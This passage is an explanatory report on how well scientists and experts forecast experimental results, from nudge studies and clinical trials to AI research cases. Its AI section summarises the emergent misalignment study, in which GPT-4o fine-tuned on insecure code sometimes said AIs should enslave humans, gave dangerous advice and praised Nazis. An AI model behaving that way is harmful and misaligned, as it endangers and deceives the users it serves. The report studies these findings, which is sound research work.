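A factor of 0.5 means the group should halve its forecasts. Missing results could also bias this estimate, since a third of the platform's 100 projects had none to compare. If studies that find nothing are slower to report, the group overestimates effects by more than the available results suggest.

### The review of 104 papers

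*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) reviews 104 papers from 2015 onwards in which people forecast research results, covering more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. It illustrates the task with an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets around the world and counted how many people tried to return them. Some wallets held no money, some about $13 and some about $94.

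| Wallet | Economists' average forecast of the return rate | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists forecast the return rate exactly for the wallets with the most money, but their forecast for the empty wallets was 30 points too high. They expected the rate to be almost the same whatever the amount, and slightly lower for the largest sum, but adding $94 raised it by 27 points. Anyone who used these forecasts to choose the wallet most likely to be returned would have chosen badly. In the button-pressing study, by contrast, even people who forecast the scores poorly ranked the treatments well.

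In an earlier, preliminary version of the review, Evans and colleagues found that across the papers with usable data, average forecasts correlated only weakly (0.28) with effects measured in standard deviations. That is far below the 0.77 in the button-pressing study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The button-pressing study covered 15 versions of one task that the forecasters understood well, while the 0.28 comes from many studies with different treatments, outcomes and forecasters, and putting them all on one scale adds error.

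The average forecast exceeded the actual difference between treatments by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the actual outcome levels by 0.35. As in the button-pressing study, most of the gain in accuracy from averaging forecasts came with the first five forecasters.

Part of the overestimate may come from how researchers select results for forecasting. Researchers collected many of the forecasts after the study had finished. A researcher who has found no effect may collect forecasts to show that the result is surprising. The forecasters don't know this, so they expect a typical effect and overestimate. In line with this, Evans and colleagues found that effects clustered more closely around zero in papers whose authors hadn't registered their plans before seeing the results. A research group can avoid the problem by collecting forecasts for every experiment before it starts.

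The forecasts were of some use for choosing between treatments. Evans and colleagues took pairs of policies that researchers had tested on the same outcome and checked whether the forecasts favoured the one that worked better. Some ways of combining the forecasts favoured the better policy more often than chance. Evans and colleagues describe the forecasts' performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate.

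### Two sets of failures

Forecasters were right only half the time on the 22 new experimental tests mentioned in the previous section. The tests come from DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme, in which researchers used an online game to test established theories about what motivates groups to innovate. They counted a hypothesis as supported if the effect went in the predicted direction and the data were at least 10 times as likely under the hypothesis as under its rival. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, collected forecasts from 39 people, most of them academics, in a survey and then in a two-week prediction market.

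The data supported only six of the 22 hypotheses. On average, the market gave the hypotheses a 58% chance of being supported, and the survey gave them 54%. Someone who always said "not supported" would have been right 73% of the time. The average Brier score, calculated from the published forecasts, was 0.27 for the market and 0.26 for the survey, both slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

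Most of the market's error came from overestimating how often hypotheses would find support. The average market price was 65% for the hypotheses that found support and 56% for the rest, which suggests a little skill at telling them apart. If every price had been 31 points lower, so that the average matched the share that found support, the market's Brier score would have been 0.18, slightly better than the 0.20 from giving every hypothesis a 27% chance. But nobody could have known the size of this correction in advance, and with 22 hypotheses the apparent skill could easily be luck. The correlation between final market prices and outcomes was 0.31, which Viganola and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero.

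The forecasts of effect size did no better. Seventeen of the 22 effects were within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. Three were larger than one standard deviation, and no average forecast came close to those.

Viganola and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. The forecasters had no p-value from an original study to use. They may have found the rule for support hard to judge, since most earlier projects used ordinary significance tests. The sample of hypotheses was also small. New experiments aren't always this hard to predict, though. In an earlier project that Viganola and colleagues cite, a survey's forecasts of effect sizes in new studies had a correlation of 0.71 with the results.

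Dillon Bowen reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*. He compared forecasts by 640 behavioural scientists from five studies with the predictions of simple rules. In three of the studies, the rule was that no treatment would have any effect, and it was more accurate than the scientists in all three.

Forecasters did worst on the gym study. Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 53 ways of nudging members of a gym chain to exercise more over four weeks, in a megastudy, a single large experiment that compares many treatments. Bowen reports that 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies expected the average nudge to add 2.5 visits a week. The actual gain was about one visit every six weeks, and the practitioners significantly overestimated the effect of every nudge.

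In the second study, 24 professors and graduate students forecast how well 22 text-message treatments would persuade Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. In the third, 237 behavioural scientists each forecast the results of 14 of the 126 randomized trials run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and messages.

| Study | Average forecast effect | Average actual effect | Squared error of the scientists | Squared error of "no effect" |
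|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits per week | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.0 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64 | 4.8 |
| Nudge-unit trials, percentage points | 5.0 | 1.6 | 55 | 7.5 |

Experience may have reduced the bias without removing it. In the nudge-unit study, people who had run more than five such trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for people who had run none. This difference could be due to chance.

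Bowen suggests that forecasters focus on the treatment and forget everything else that affects the outcome. For example, a gym member who gets an encouraging message still has the same job and diet and faces the same weather. Machine-learning researchers could make the same mistake. After months of work on a training method, a researcher may think mainly about how it should work and much less about the rest of the training, which also shapes the model's answers.

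Bowen's other two studies are less damning. In the replication project on psychology papers from 2008, psychologists had an average Brier score of 0.31, no better than a rule that assumes every published effect is false. For the button-pressing study, Bowen drew straight lines between the three scores the experts had seen and used them to predict the rest. This model assumes that people respond only to the money they expect to earn. It was as accurate as the economists when it treated money for the Red Cross as worthless to participants. When it treated that money as equal to their own pay, it did better than the economists, but the difference could have been due to chance.

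The economists did overestimate psychological effects. They predicted that a two-week delay in payment would lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25. However, Bowen scored each economist separately. The average forecast of all the experts would probably have beaten his better model. It missed by a mean of 94 points, with only one miss above 200, while the model's typical error was about 186 points (the square root of its average squared error).

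### How a useful forecast can lose to "no effect"

In the gym study, averaging the practitioners' forecasts would still leave them much less accurate than predicting no effect. Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person, but keeps the ones that everyone shares. The practitioners overestimated the nudges' effects by about 2.32 visits a week on average, so the squared error of their average forecast would be at least 2.32², or about 5.4, compared with 0.03 for predicting no effect. In the flu study, most of the scientists' error came from disagreement. Their shared overestimate accounts for only about 6 of the 64 in the table, which is close to the 4.8 for predicting no effect.

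This shared error can make an informative forecast less accurate than a prediction of no effect. Suppose forecasters predict three times the true effect for every treatment. They rank the treatments perfectly, and the correlation between their forecasts and the results is 1. But when the true effect is 2 points, they predict 6 and miss by 4, while someone who predicts no effect misses by 2. When forecasts are scored by how far they miss, forecasters do worse than a prediction of no effect whenever they exaggerate by more than a factor of two. The average forecast was about 2.1 times the actual effect in the flu study, 3.1 times in the nudge-unit trials and 15 times in the gym study.

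Real forecasts also contain noise, so imagine that a team has tried four training methods to reduce deception.

| Method | Forecast fall in the deception rate, in points | Actual fall | Halved forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The forecasts have a correlation of 0.85 with the results, and the only mistake in their ranking is that C and D are the wrong way round. Yet their average squared error is 17.5, while predicting no effect would have scored 11.5. Halving the forecasts brings the error down to 1. It leaves the ranking and the correlation exactly as they were. (The formula above gives a factor of 0.44 for these numbers, so halving is close to the best correction.)

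How good these forecasts look depends on the benchmark. Someone who picked a fall at random between 0 and 20 points would have an average squared error of about 85, so the forecasters look excellent by comparison. Evans and colleagues compare forecasts with both random guesses and an "uninformed" rule, such as predicting no effect, and warn that the choice can change the conclusion. Bowen mostly used the uninformed rule, which is harder to beat. DellaVigna and Pope's headline figures include correlations, which stay the same when forecasts exaggerate every effect by the same proportion. Much of the apparent conflict between their conclusions comes from these different ways of measuring accuracy.

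The right comparison depends on what the team has to decide. If it can develop only one of the four methods, the ranking matters most. A team that followed the forecasts would choose D and get a fall of 4 points. A random choice would give a fall of 3 points on average, and the best choice 5. Predicting no effect doesn't help with this decision because it ranks all four methods equally.

If the team needs a fall of 8 points to justify adopting a new method, the size of the effect matters most. Based on the raw forecasts, the team would go ahead with C and D, but both would produce falls well below 8 points. Predicting no effect or halving the forecasts would have led to the right decision.

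## How scientists do when the study is their own

Nearly all the forecasters discussed so far were judging other people's studies. A researcher forecasting her own experiment knows more than they did, but there are also more reasons she might get it wrong. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, where lead investigators overestimated their chances of a positive result and were far too confident about recruiting enough patients and finishing on time.

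### Why a researcher's own study is different

The researcher with the honesty training method has private knowledge of her study, and such knowledge can matter a lot. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures on Manifold, a play-money prediction site. A typical question was whether the person would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the right answer, compared with only 9% for the trades of the person who posted the question in markets about outside events.

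People don't always use what they know, though. In the psychology research that Chen and colleagues review, people who predict their own behaviour tend to imagine their plan unfolding and overlook how similar plans turned out. Psychologists call the resulting optimism the planning fallacy. Observers draw more on past cases and are less optimistic. A researcher may picture each stage of her training run going well, while a colleague remembers that the last three methods had no effect.

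The researcher also wants a positive result, and not only out of pride. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that papers with more positive findings tended to have more citations. According to Chen and colleagues, the direct evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely is mixed, although it is clear in some settings. For instance, people who earn a reward for finishing quickly predict that they will finish sooner.

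Even a researcher who didn't care about the result could overestimate her chances, because she chose the hypothesis for its promise. Suppose she has ten ideas, each with a 40% chance of working, and her estimates of those chances have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. She will test the idea she rates highest, and her estimate for it will average about 71%. A colleague who makes errors of the same size, but sees only the chosen idea, will estimate 40% on average. Her estimate is higher even though neither of them is biased, because she picked the idea she happened to overrate most.

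Finally, a researcher can influence the result she is forecasting. Suppose she predicts that the deception rate will halve, and it falls to 11%, just short of halving. She can then try another reasonable definition of a deceptive answer, and her forecast may come true because of a choice she made after seeing the data. With this much freedom, she can build up a good forecasting record while being wrong about how well her methods work.

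### Investigators forecasting their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. Each investigator gave the probability that their own trial would:

- find a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome, the main result it was set up to measure
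- recruit its full target number of patients
- close by the date in its registration record.

Benjamin and colleagues then followed the trials until they had primary results for 104 of them. They could check recruitment and closing dates for more of the trials.

| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Score from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
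| Positive result | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closing on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The last column shows the score from using the success rate of comparable trials as the forecast for every trial. That rate was 48% for results, 54% for recruitment and 27% for closing on time. The investigators' forecasts of results scored about as well as this base rate or a constant 50%. Their forecasts of recruitment and closing on time scored far worse than either.

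The investigators had some ability to tell which trials would succeed. Given one trial that succeeded and one that didn't, there was a 76% chance that the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher forecast. The SCORE teams ranked published papers about as well. But the investigators' Brier score was no better than that of a constant 50% forecast, because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration added 0.064 to the score, so fixing it would have lowered the score to about 0.19.

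Optimism explains less than half of that penalty. The average forecast was 16 percentage points too high, which accounts for about 0.16², or 0.03. The rest arose because the size of the error varied with the investigators' confidence. More than a fifth of investigators gave their trial at least a 90% chance of a positive result, and 15% gave it a chance of 10% or less.

Benjamin and colleagues point out that very high forecasts rarely make sense for a trial with 80% power. Even if the treatment works exactly as well as planned, the trial has a one in five chance of missing it. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance of the planned effect, and otherwise no effect, should say:

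0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.41

The 0.025 is the chance that a significant benefit appears by luck. This calculation gives nearly the trials' actual success rate. An alignment researcher can do the same calculation for her own experiment, and it will often lower her forecast.

Shared optimism accounts for most of the calibration penalty for recruitment and closing dates. Lowering every forecast by the average overestimate would have cut the Brier scores to about 0.25 for recruitment and 0.17 for closing dates. Those scores are still only about as good as using the base rate, because the investigators could barely tell which trials would succeed. They did worst on the questions where they should have had the most inside knowledge. The scoring was strict, since a trial that recruited 99 of its 100 patients counted as a failure, but the investigators were asked about the full target. *Using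 evidence when planning for trial recruitment* quotes Muench's Third Law, an old joke among trialists, which advises dividing the number of patients promised by at least 10.

These numbers warrant caution because only 17% of the investigators replied and nobody paid them for accuracy. Some may also have wanted to sound confident about their own trial. Each investigator made only one forecast per question, so the scores describe the group and can't show whether any one investigator was overconfident.

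The study also has no outside forecasts of the same trials. For a rough comparison, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* reports 1,217 forecasts by 148 cancer experts about 25 trials. The experts ranked the trials slightly less well than the investigators ranked theirs, at 70% to 73% on the same measure. But their calibration penalty was only 0.01, and their Brier scores were 0.21 and 0.22 in the study's two groups. These results would fit investigators knowing a little more about their own trials but being much too confident. The difference could also come from the trials, since only 12 of the investigators' 104 were about cancer. In an earlier study that Benjamin and colleagues cite, cancer experts made poor, overconfident forecasts of trial results.

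### Effects that trialists planned for

Few investigators write down a probability for their result, but to work out how many patients a trial needs, almost all of them have to state how large a benefit it should be able to detect. Researchers can treat this planned effect as an implicit forecast and compare it with the observed effect, with little extra work, across trials covering thousands of patients.

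*Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2011) compares the effects that investigators expected when planning their trials with the effects they observed. It covers 359 large cancer trials run by research groups under the US National Cancer Institute. The expected effect is divided by the observed effect, so 1 is a match and a higher number is an overestimate. The median was 1.34 in trials with a conclusive result and 1.86 in the others. Only 17% of the trials found the expected effect.

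Later studies of other diseases found similar results. Olivier, Struss and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, found that the planned effect was larger than the observed effect in four in five of 344 trials. If the plans had been unbiased, about half would have been too high by chance. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, found the same share in 50 Dutch trials, where the median planned effect was 0.60 standard deviations and the median observed effect was 0.43.

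The link between optimism and inconclusive results is partly statistical, because a trial is more likely to miss significance when it finds a smaller effect than its investigators planned for, whatever the reason for the shortfall. So the higher ratio in the inconclusive trials that Djulbegovic and colleagues studied doesn't show that the investigators in those trials were more biased than the rest.

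The larger problem is that a planned effect also has to justify a sample size. Suppose a team can recruit only 90 patients. To claim 80% power for a simple comparison of two groups, it has to plan for an effect of about 0.6. If it expects only 0.43, planning for that effect would give it a little over 50% power, and a funder or ethics committee may object. The team could therefore write 0.6 in the protocol without believing it. Benjamin and colleagues also make this argument, and suggest that investigators may inflate the planned effect because they are realistic about how few patients they can recruit. Their results make that a little harder to accept, since investigators weren't realistic about recruitment. But investigators may still have known that a much larger trial wasn't feasible.

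Planned effects can also be lower than what a team expects, because some teams plan for the smallest benefit that would matter to patients. In the Dutch trials, 46% of protocols didn't explain where the planned effect came from, so a reader can't tell whether those planned effects are forecasts. The ethics committee asked for a justification of the chosen figures in only three of the 50 trials.

Jansen and colleagues found little or no overestimation in trials that used pilot data, but a lot in trials that relied on expert opinion or a conventional effect size. The groups were very small, and the trials with pilot data were probably also more often industry-funded. Still, the result fits the idea that inside knowledge helps when researchers use it in their forecasts.

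### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported 96% of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers and 44% of those in the registered reports.

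A psychologist who gave every one of her hypotheses a 90% chance would have an excellent Brier score of 0.04 if they held up as often as those in the ordinary papers. If they held up only as often as those in the registered reports, her score would be 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. A researcher who learns what to expect from her field's published papers will therefore be badly overconfident about a study whose result she can't hide or adjust.

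Most of the gap between 96% and 44% probably has little to do with what scientists expected. Journals reject null results, authors leave them unpublished, and flexible analysis turns some of them into positive ones. Some authors also state a hypothesis they formed after seeing the data, which can't show what they expected beforehand. O'Mahony looked for signs of this in 12 ordinary papers and 12 registered reports and found them only in the ordinary papers.

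The 44% is more useful because it gives a rough base rate. O'Mahony's larger sample supports it. Among 140 registered reports that contained hypotheses, from psychology, health and related fields, the numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses were almost equal. But researchers may state a hypothesis without giving it more than a 50% chance. A researcher may test an idea she gives 30% because it would be important if true, and a team repeating someone else's study may state the original hypothesis while doubting it. Without recorded probabilities, nobody can tell whether these researchers were too optimistic, or by how much.

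### Policymakers and the programmes they run

People can have a stake in a result without running the study. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. The respondents imagined cash transfer or school meal programmes in a place where school enrolment was already 90%, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment.

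Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. Their guesses may have been more accurate than the researchers', even though people with a stake might be expected to be too optimistic. Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with 36 real estimates for cash transfers. Within the possible range of 0 to 10 percentage points, the estimates averaged 4.4, and the policymakers' best guesses had a similar distribution. The policymakers' certainty is harder to justify, because the real estimates varied widely.

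Vivalt and Coville then showed people new results that were better or worse than they had expected. People adjusted their expectations more after good news than after bad news, with no clear difference between the groups. A researcher reading her own pilot runs could make the same mistake. However, the programmes in the survey were hypothetical, so we can't tell from it how policymakers would forecast a programme they had designed themselves.

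### Separating the two kinds of optimism

None of this establishes that researchers are more optimistic about their own work than about anyone else's. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters also overestimate the effects of other people's treatments, so the lead investigators may just have had the same bias.

Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, came closest to testing whether scientists' forecasts favour their own studies. They asked 71 neurology experts, some of them co-investigators on the trials and others independent, to forecast three trials due to close within six months. The two groups were about equally accurate, and according to Benjamin and colleagues, the co-investigators were no more optimistic about the treatments. This is evidence against a large bias, but it covers only three trials, and a co-investigator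 may have much less at stake than the person who designed the trial.

A better test would have researchers forecast both their own and each other's studies, answering the same questions. Suppose two alignment teams are each about to test a training method. One researcher gives her own method a 75% chance of halving deception and the other team's method 50%. She may be favouring her own work, or her method may be better. If the other team also gives her method 75% and its own 50%, it is more likely that her method is better. If the other team gives its own method 75% and hers 50%, each team is rating its own work higher.

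Even then, both teams' extra confidence in their own experiments could be reasonable, because each may have seen encouraging pilot runs that the other hasn't. Sharing the pilot data before anyone forecasts would remove some of this difference in information, and the results of enough experiments would show whether the extra confidence was justified. Outsiders also need to know how similar projects have turned out. On Manifold, traders overestimated how often people would achieve their own goals, even in markets where the person with the goal never traded. Chen and colleagues think strangers may rely on the person's stated goal because they lack a record of similar cases to judge by. An outside forecaster who has read only the other team's proposal has much the same problem.

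## How AI and alignment researchers have done so far

Hardly anyone has recorded forecasts of alignment experiments, so nobody can give an accuracy figure for alignment researchers like the ones for replications or clinical trials. There are only a handful of cases, and in most of them the forecasts were far off. Two of the cases below concern how a trained model behaves, which the researcher with the honesty method also wants to know. The other two are randomized trials of people using AI tools, and most of the forecasters were from outside alignment research.

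### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, Owain Evans, Jan Betley and their colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They used 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user who seemed to be a beginner asked for simple code, and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw.

Evans (2025) reports in *Emergent Misalignment* that some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code were normal, but in others it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for the Nazis. The team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. The effect disappeared when the training code was secure, and almost disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code and given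 a reason.

The team found the effect by accident. A commentary from the time, *on emergent misalignment*, quotes Betley's account. The team had trained the models for an earlier project, to see whether they could report that they wrote insecure code. When the team also asked whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

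Before releasing the paper, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to read a long list of possible experimental results and judge how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Overall, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and says he isn't aware of any theory or argument that had predicted the effect.

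Mixing real results with false ones was a good idea. If the team had asked only about emergent misalignment, people could have guessed from the question that something odd had happened. Hindsight also couldn't affect the answers, because nobody knew which results were real.

But a surprise rating isn't a probability, so we can't compute a Brier score from it. A specific detail can also surprise someone who thought the general result was plausible. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance that the model will misbehave outside coding, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance it will praise Hitler. She then gives a 3% chance that it will praise Hitler, and will rate that result as very surprising even though she took the broader possibility seriously. Any one item on a long list of odd results may also look unlikely. A stronger test is whether the researchers found the real results more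 surprising than the false ones.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

After the paper came out, some people said the result was obvious. One argued that a model trained to undermine its users in one area would naturally become misaligned more broadly. Evans replied that the researchers in the survey hadn't expected it, and the critic said he disagreed with those researchers. They made little further progress because the critic had no forecast from before the paper to cite.

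Colin Fraser, another commenter, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. According to *on emergent misalignment*, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. The commentary gives him only a little credit, because so many different results would have fit that prediction.

Some people who worry about AI risk make a similar claim. They had long expected training to generalize in strange, unpredictable ways, and they see emergent misalignment as one more example. Others reply that its form was new. They had expected misaligned models to have alien, inscrutable goals, but these models behaved like cartoon villains.

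How much credit a forecaster deserves for a general expectation depends on the question. Suppose someone is sure that fine-tuning on insecure code will cause some strange new behaviour, but can think of 100 equally likely kinds. If the question is which kind will appear, he gives 1% to the right answer and gets a log score of 4.61, where 0 is perfect. If the question is whether any strange behaviour will appear, his score is nearly perfect. His view would be a good reason to test fine-tuned models widely before releasing them, but it wouldn't help him choose which of the 100 behaviours to test for first.

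Expert reviewers also disagreed about how surprising the result was. *Nature* published its referees' reports on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another called it an "unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round of review, but wrote in the second that it seemed "readily explicable" through earlier findings. The main one was that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, training on a narrow dataset could switch off refusal everywhere.

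The team replied that this explains a different effect. A model that has lost its ability to refuse helps users who ask for something harmful, whereas the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests but sometimes gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The reply seems right to me about the earlier finding, but the referee also cited other work on models that learn the wrong goal, and that link is harder to dismiss.

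The referee may have changed their mind because of hindsight bias, or because they thought harder about the earlier work. In either case, explaining a result is much easier than predicting it. The earlier finding had been public for months, and the researchers in the survey still didn't expect the result.

A commenter called Janus did better at predicting a follow-up result. Janus hadn't yet read the paper but expected stronger models to show stronger effects. Two months later, Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers substantially more often than GPT-4o. A coin toss would get the direction right half the time, so this one forecast is weak evidence, but it suggests that forecasting becomes easier once a first experiment has shown what kind of effect to expect.

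### How large the surprise was

The case also depends on how broad the misalignment was. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites the survey as a sign of an "alarming gap in our understanding". Its models, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The best open model in the original work, which was trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

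A commenter on their post doubted that either set of experiments showed broad misalignment. By the commenter's figures, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions in the paper's main set. On a second, preregistered set, the rate was 5.7%, barely above the 5.2% for a model trained only to comply with harmful requests. The commenter also thought that going from bad medical advice to other bad advice was a small generalization. Ed and Anna replied that recommending the wrong vitamin was very different from suggesting that a user murder her husband.

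A forecast that fewer than 10% of GPT-4o's answers would be misaligned would have been wrong on the main questions and right on the preregistered ones. The measured rate can also change with the judge or the cutoff, according to work cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it can change with minor features of the training data.

### The maze-solving network

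In 2023, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout asked for forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* before publishing the results. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Shard theory, which TurnTrout's team favoured, holds that training gives an agent several motivations that become active in different situations, rather than one overall goal.

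The team was studying a small network that controlled a mouse in a maze. In training, the mouse started in the bottom-left corner and earned a reward for reaching the cheese. The cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so the network could have learned to find cheese, to head for the top right, or some mixture. The team moved the cheese elsewhere to find out which it had learned.

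Team members had recorded their own predictions throughout the project, partly to protect themselves from hindsight bias. TurnTrout then asked readers to do the same before seeing the results. Some questions were open, such as what the mouse would do when the cheese was somewhere new. Others asked for probabilities. Two readers who posted detailed answers gave these:

| Statement | Reader A | Reader B |
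|---|---|---|
| A simple statistical test on activity halfway through the network can locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Many of the network's early channels are very easy to interpret | 55% | 80% |
| The team can change what the mouse aims for without harming its general maze-solving | 25% | 12% |
| Hand-editing the network's activity cannot send the mouse to a range of chosen squares | 75% | 7% |

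Both readers expected the mouse to go to the cheese when it was close and to the top right otherwise. That was a good forecast. The team later reported that the network pursued more than one goal depending on the situation. It also found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly control the mouse by altering them. (Reader A had talked to the team about its results and may have had some help.)

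The probabilities are harder to score. Those in the last row are far apart, but the readers answered different versions of the question. Reader A's version required success in at least 75% of mazes, and Reader B's had no such condition. "Partly control" doesn't clearly settle either version. Reader B also declined to give probabilities for questions about what the team would conclude, writing "conclude what you want" instead.

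One question was whether the network had a single goal, several goals that depended on the situation, or something weirder. Reader B gave 0.5% to a single goal and 99% to something weirder, and said the middle option depended on the definition. The team's conclusion is closest to the middle option, which would make 99% a very bad forecast. But shard theory also predicts the middle option, so the people deciding the answer had a stake in it, and a sceptic could classify the same network as something weirder.

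### METR's trial of AI coding tools

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI. A forecast of no effect would have been off by 19 percentage points, less than half of the developers' error of 43 points.

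The developers were forecasting their own work, and they knew the code and their own habits. This may be why they came closer than the outside experts, but they were still wrong about the direction of the effect. Taking part in the trial barely improved their estimates, and afterwards they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. A researcher who has used a method for months can therefore be badly wrong about whether it has helped, unless she has measured its effect.

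The trial was small, and its margin of error ran from about 2% to 39% longer. In a second round that METR started in August 2025 with newer tools, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the trial, and others left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

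The forecasters were wrong about the AI tools of early 2025, and perhaps less wrong about the tools available a year later. A forecast about an AI system needs to name the model and the date, because otherwise people on both sides can claim they were right.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Its eight-week trial measured how many of 153 participants could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless type of virus often used in research. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

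The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results. They were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts of how many participants would complete all three tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
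|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, the actual rates amount to roughly five successes in the internet group and four in the other. With so few successes, chance could easily explain the gap between the groups. The trial couldn't have detected a small benefit, though it could have detected the benefit that most people expected. Four successes among about 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so the overall forecast of 27% for that group and the superforecasters' 16% were both too high. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was compatible with that group's result.

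The overall forecasts imply that language models would add about 15 percentage points. Vivalt recommends halving forecasts of treatment effects, which would give 7.5 points here, still well above the trial's result.

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. They may have found it hard to imagine how difficult routine laboratory work is for someone who has never done it. The virologists expected language models to add about 10 points, and the superforecasters expected about 8.

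The superforecasters' lead is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, although the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst in more than 75% of simulated resamples. They also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers. Of the 15 most accurate people, 10 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists.

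### How the result changed beliefs about risk

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

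These changes are small for forecasters who had overestimated the AI-assisted group's success rate by a factor of five, but they could be reasonable. The trial tested mid-2025 models, while an outbreak in 2028 would depend on later models and on many things unrelated to beginners' laboratory skills. The forecasters expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030.

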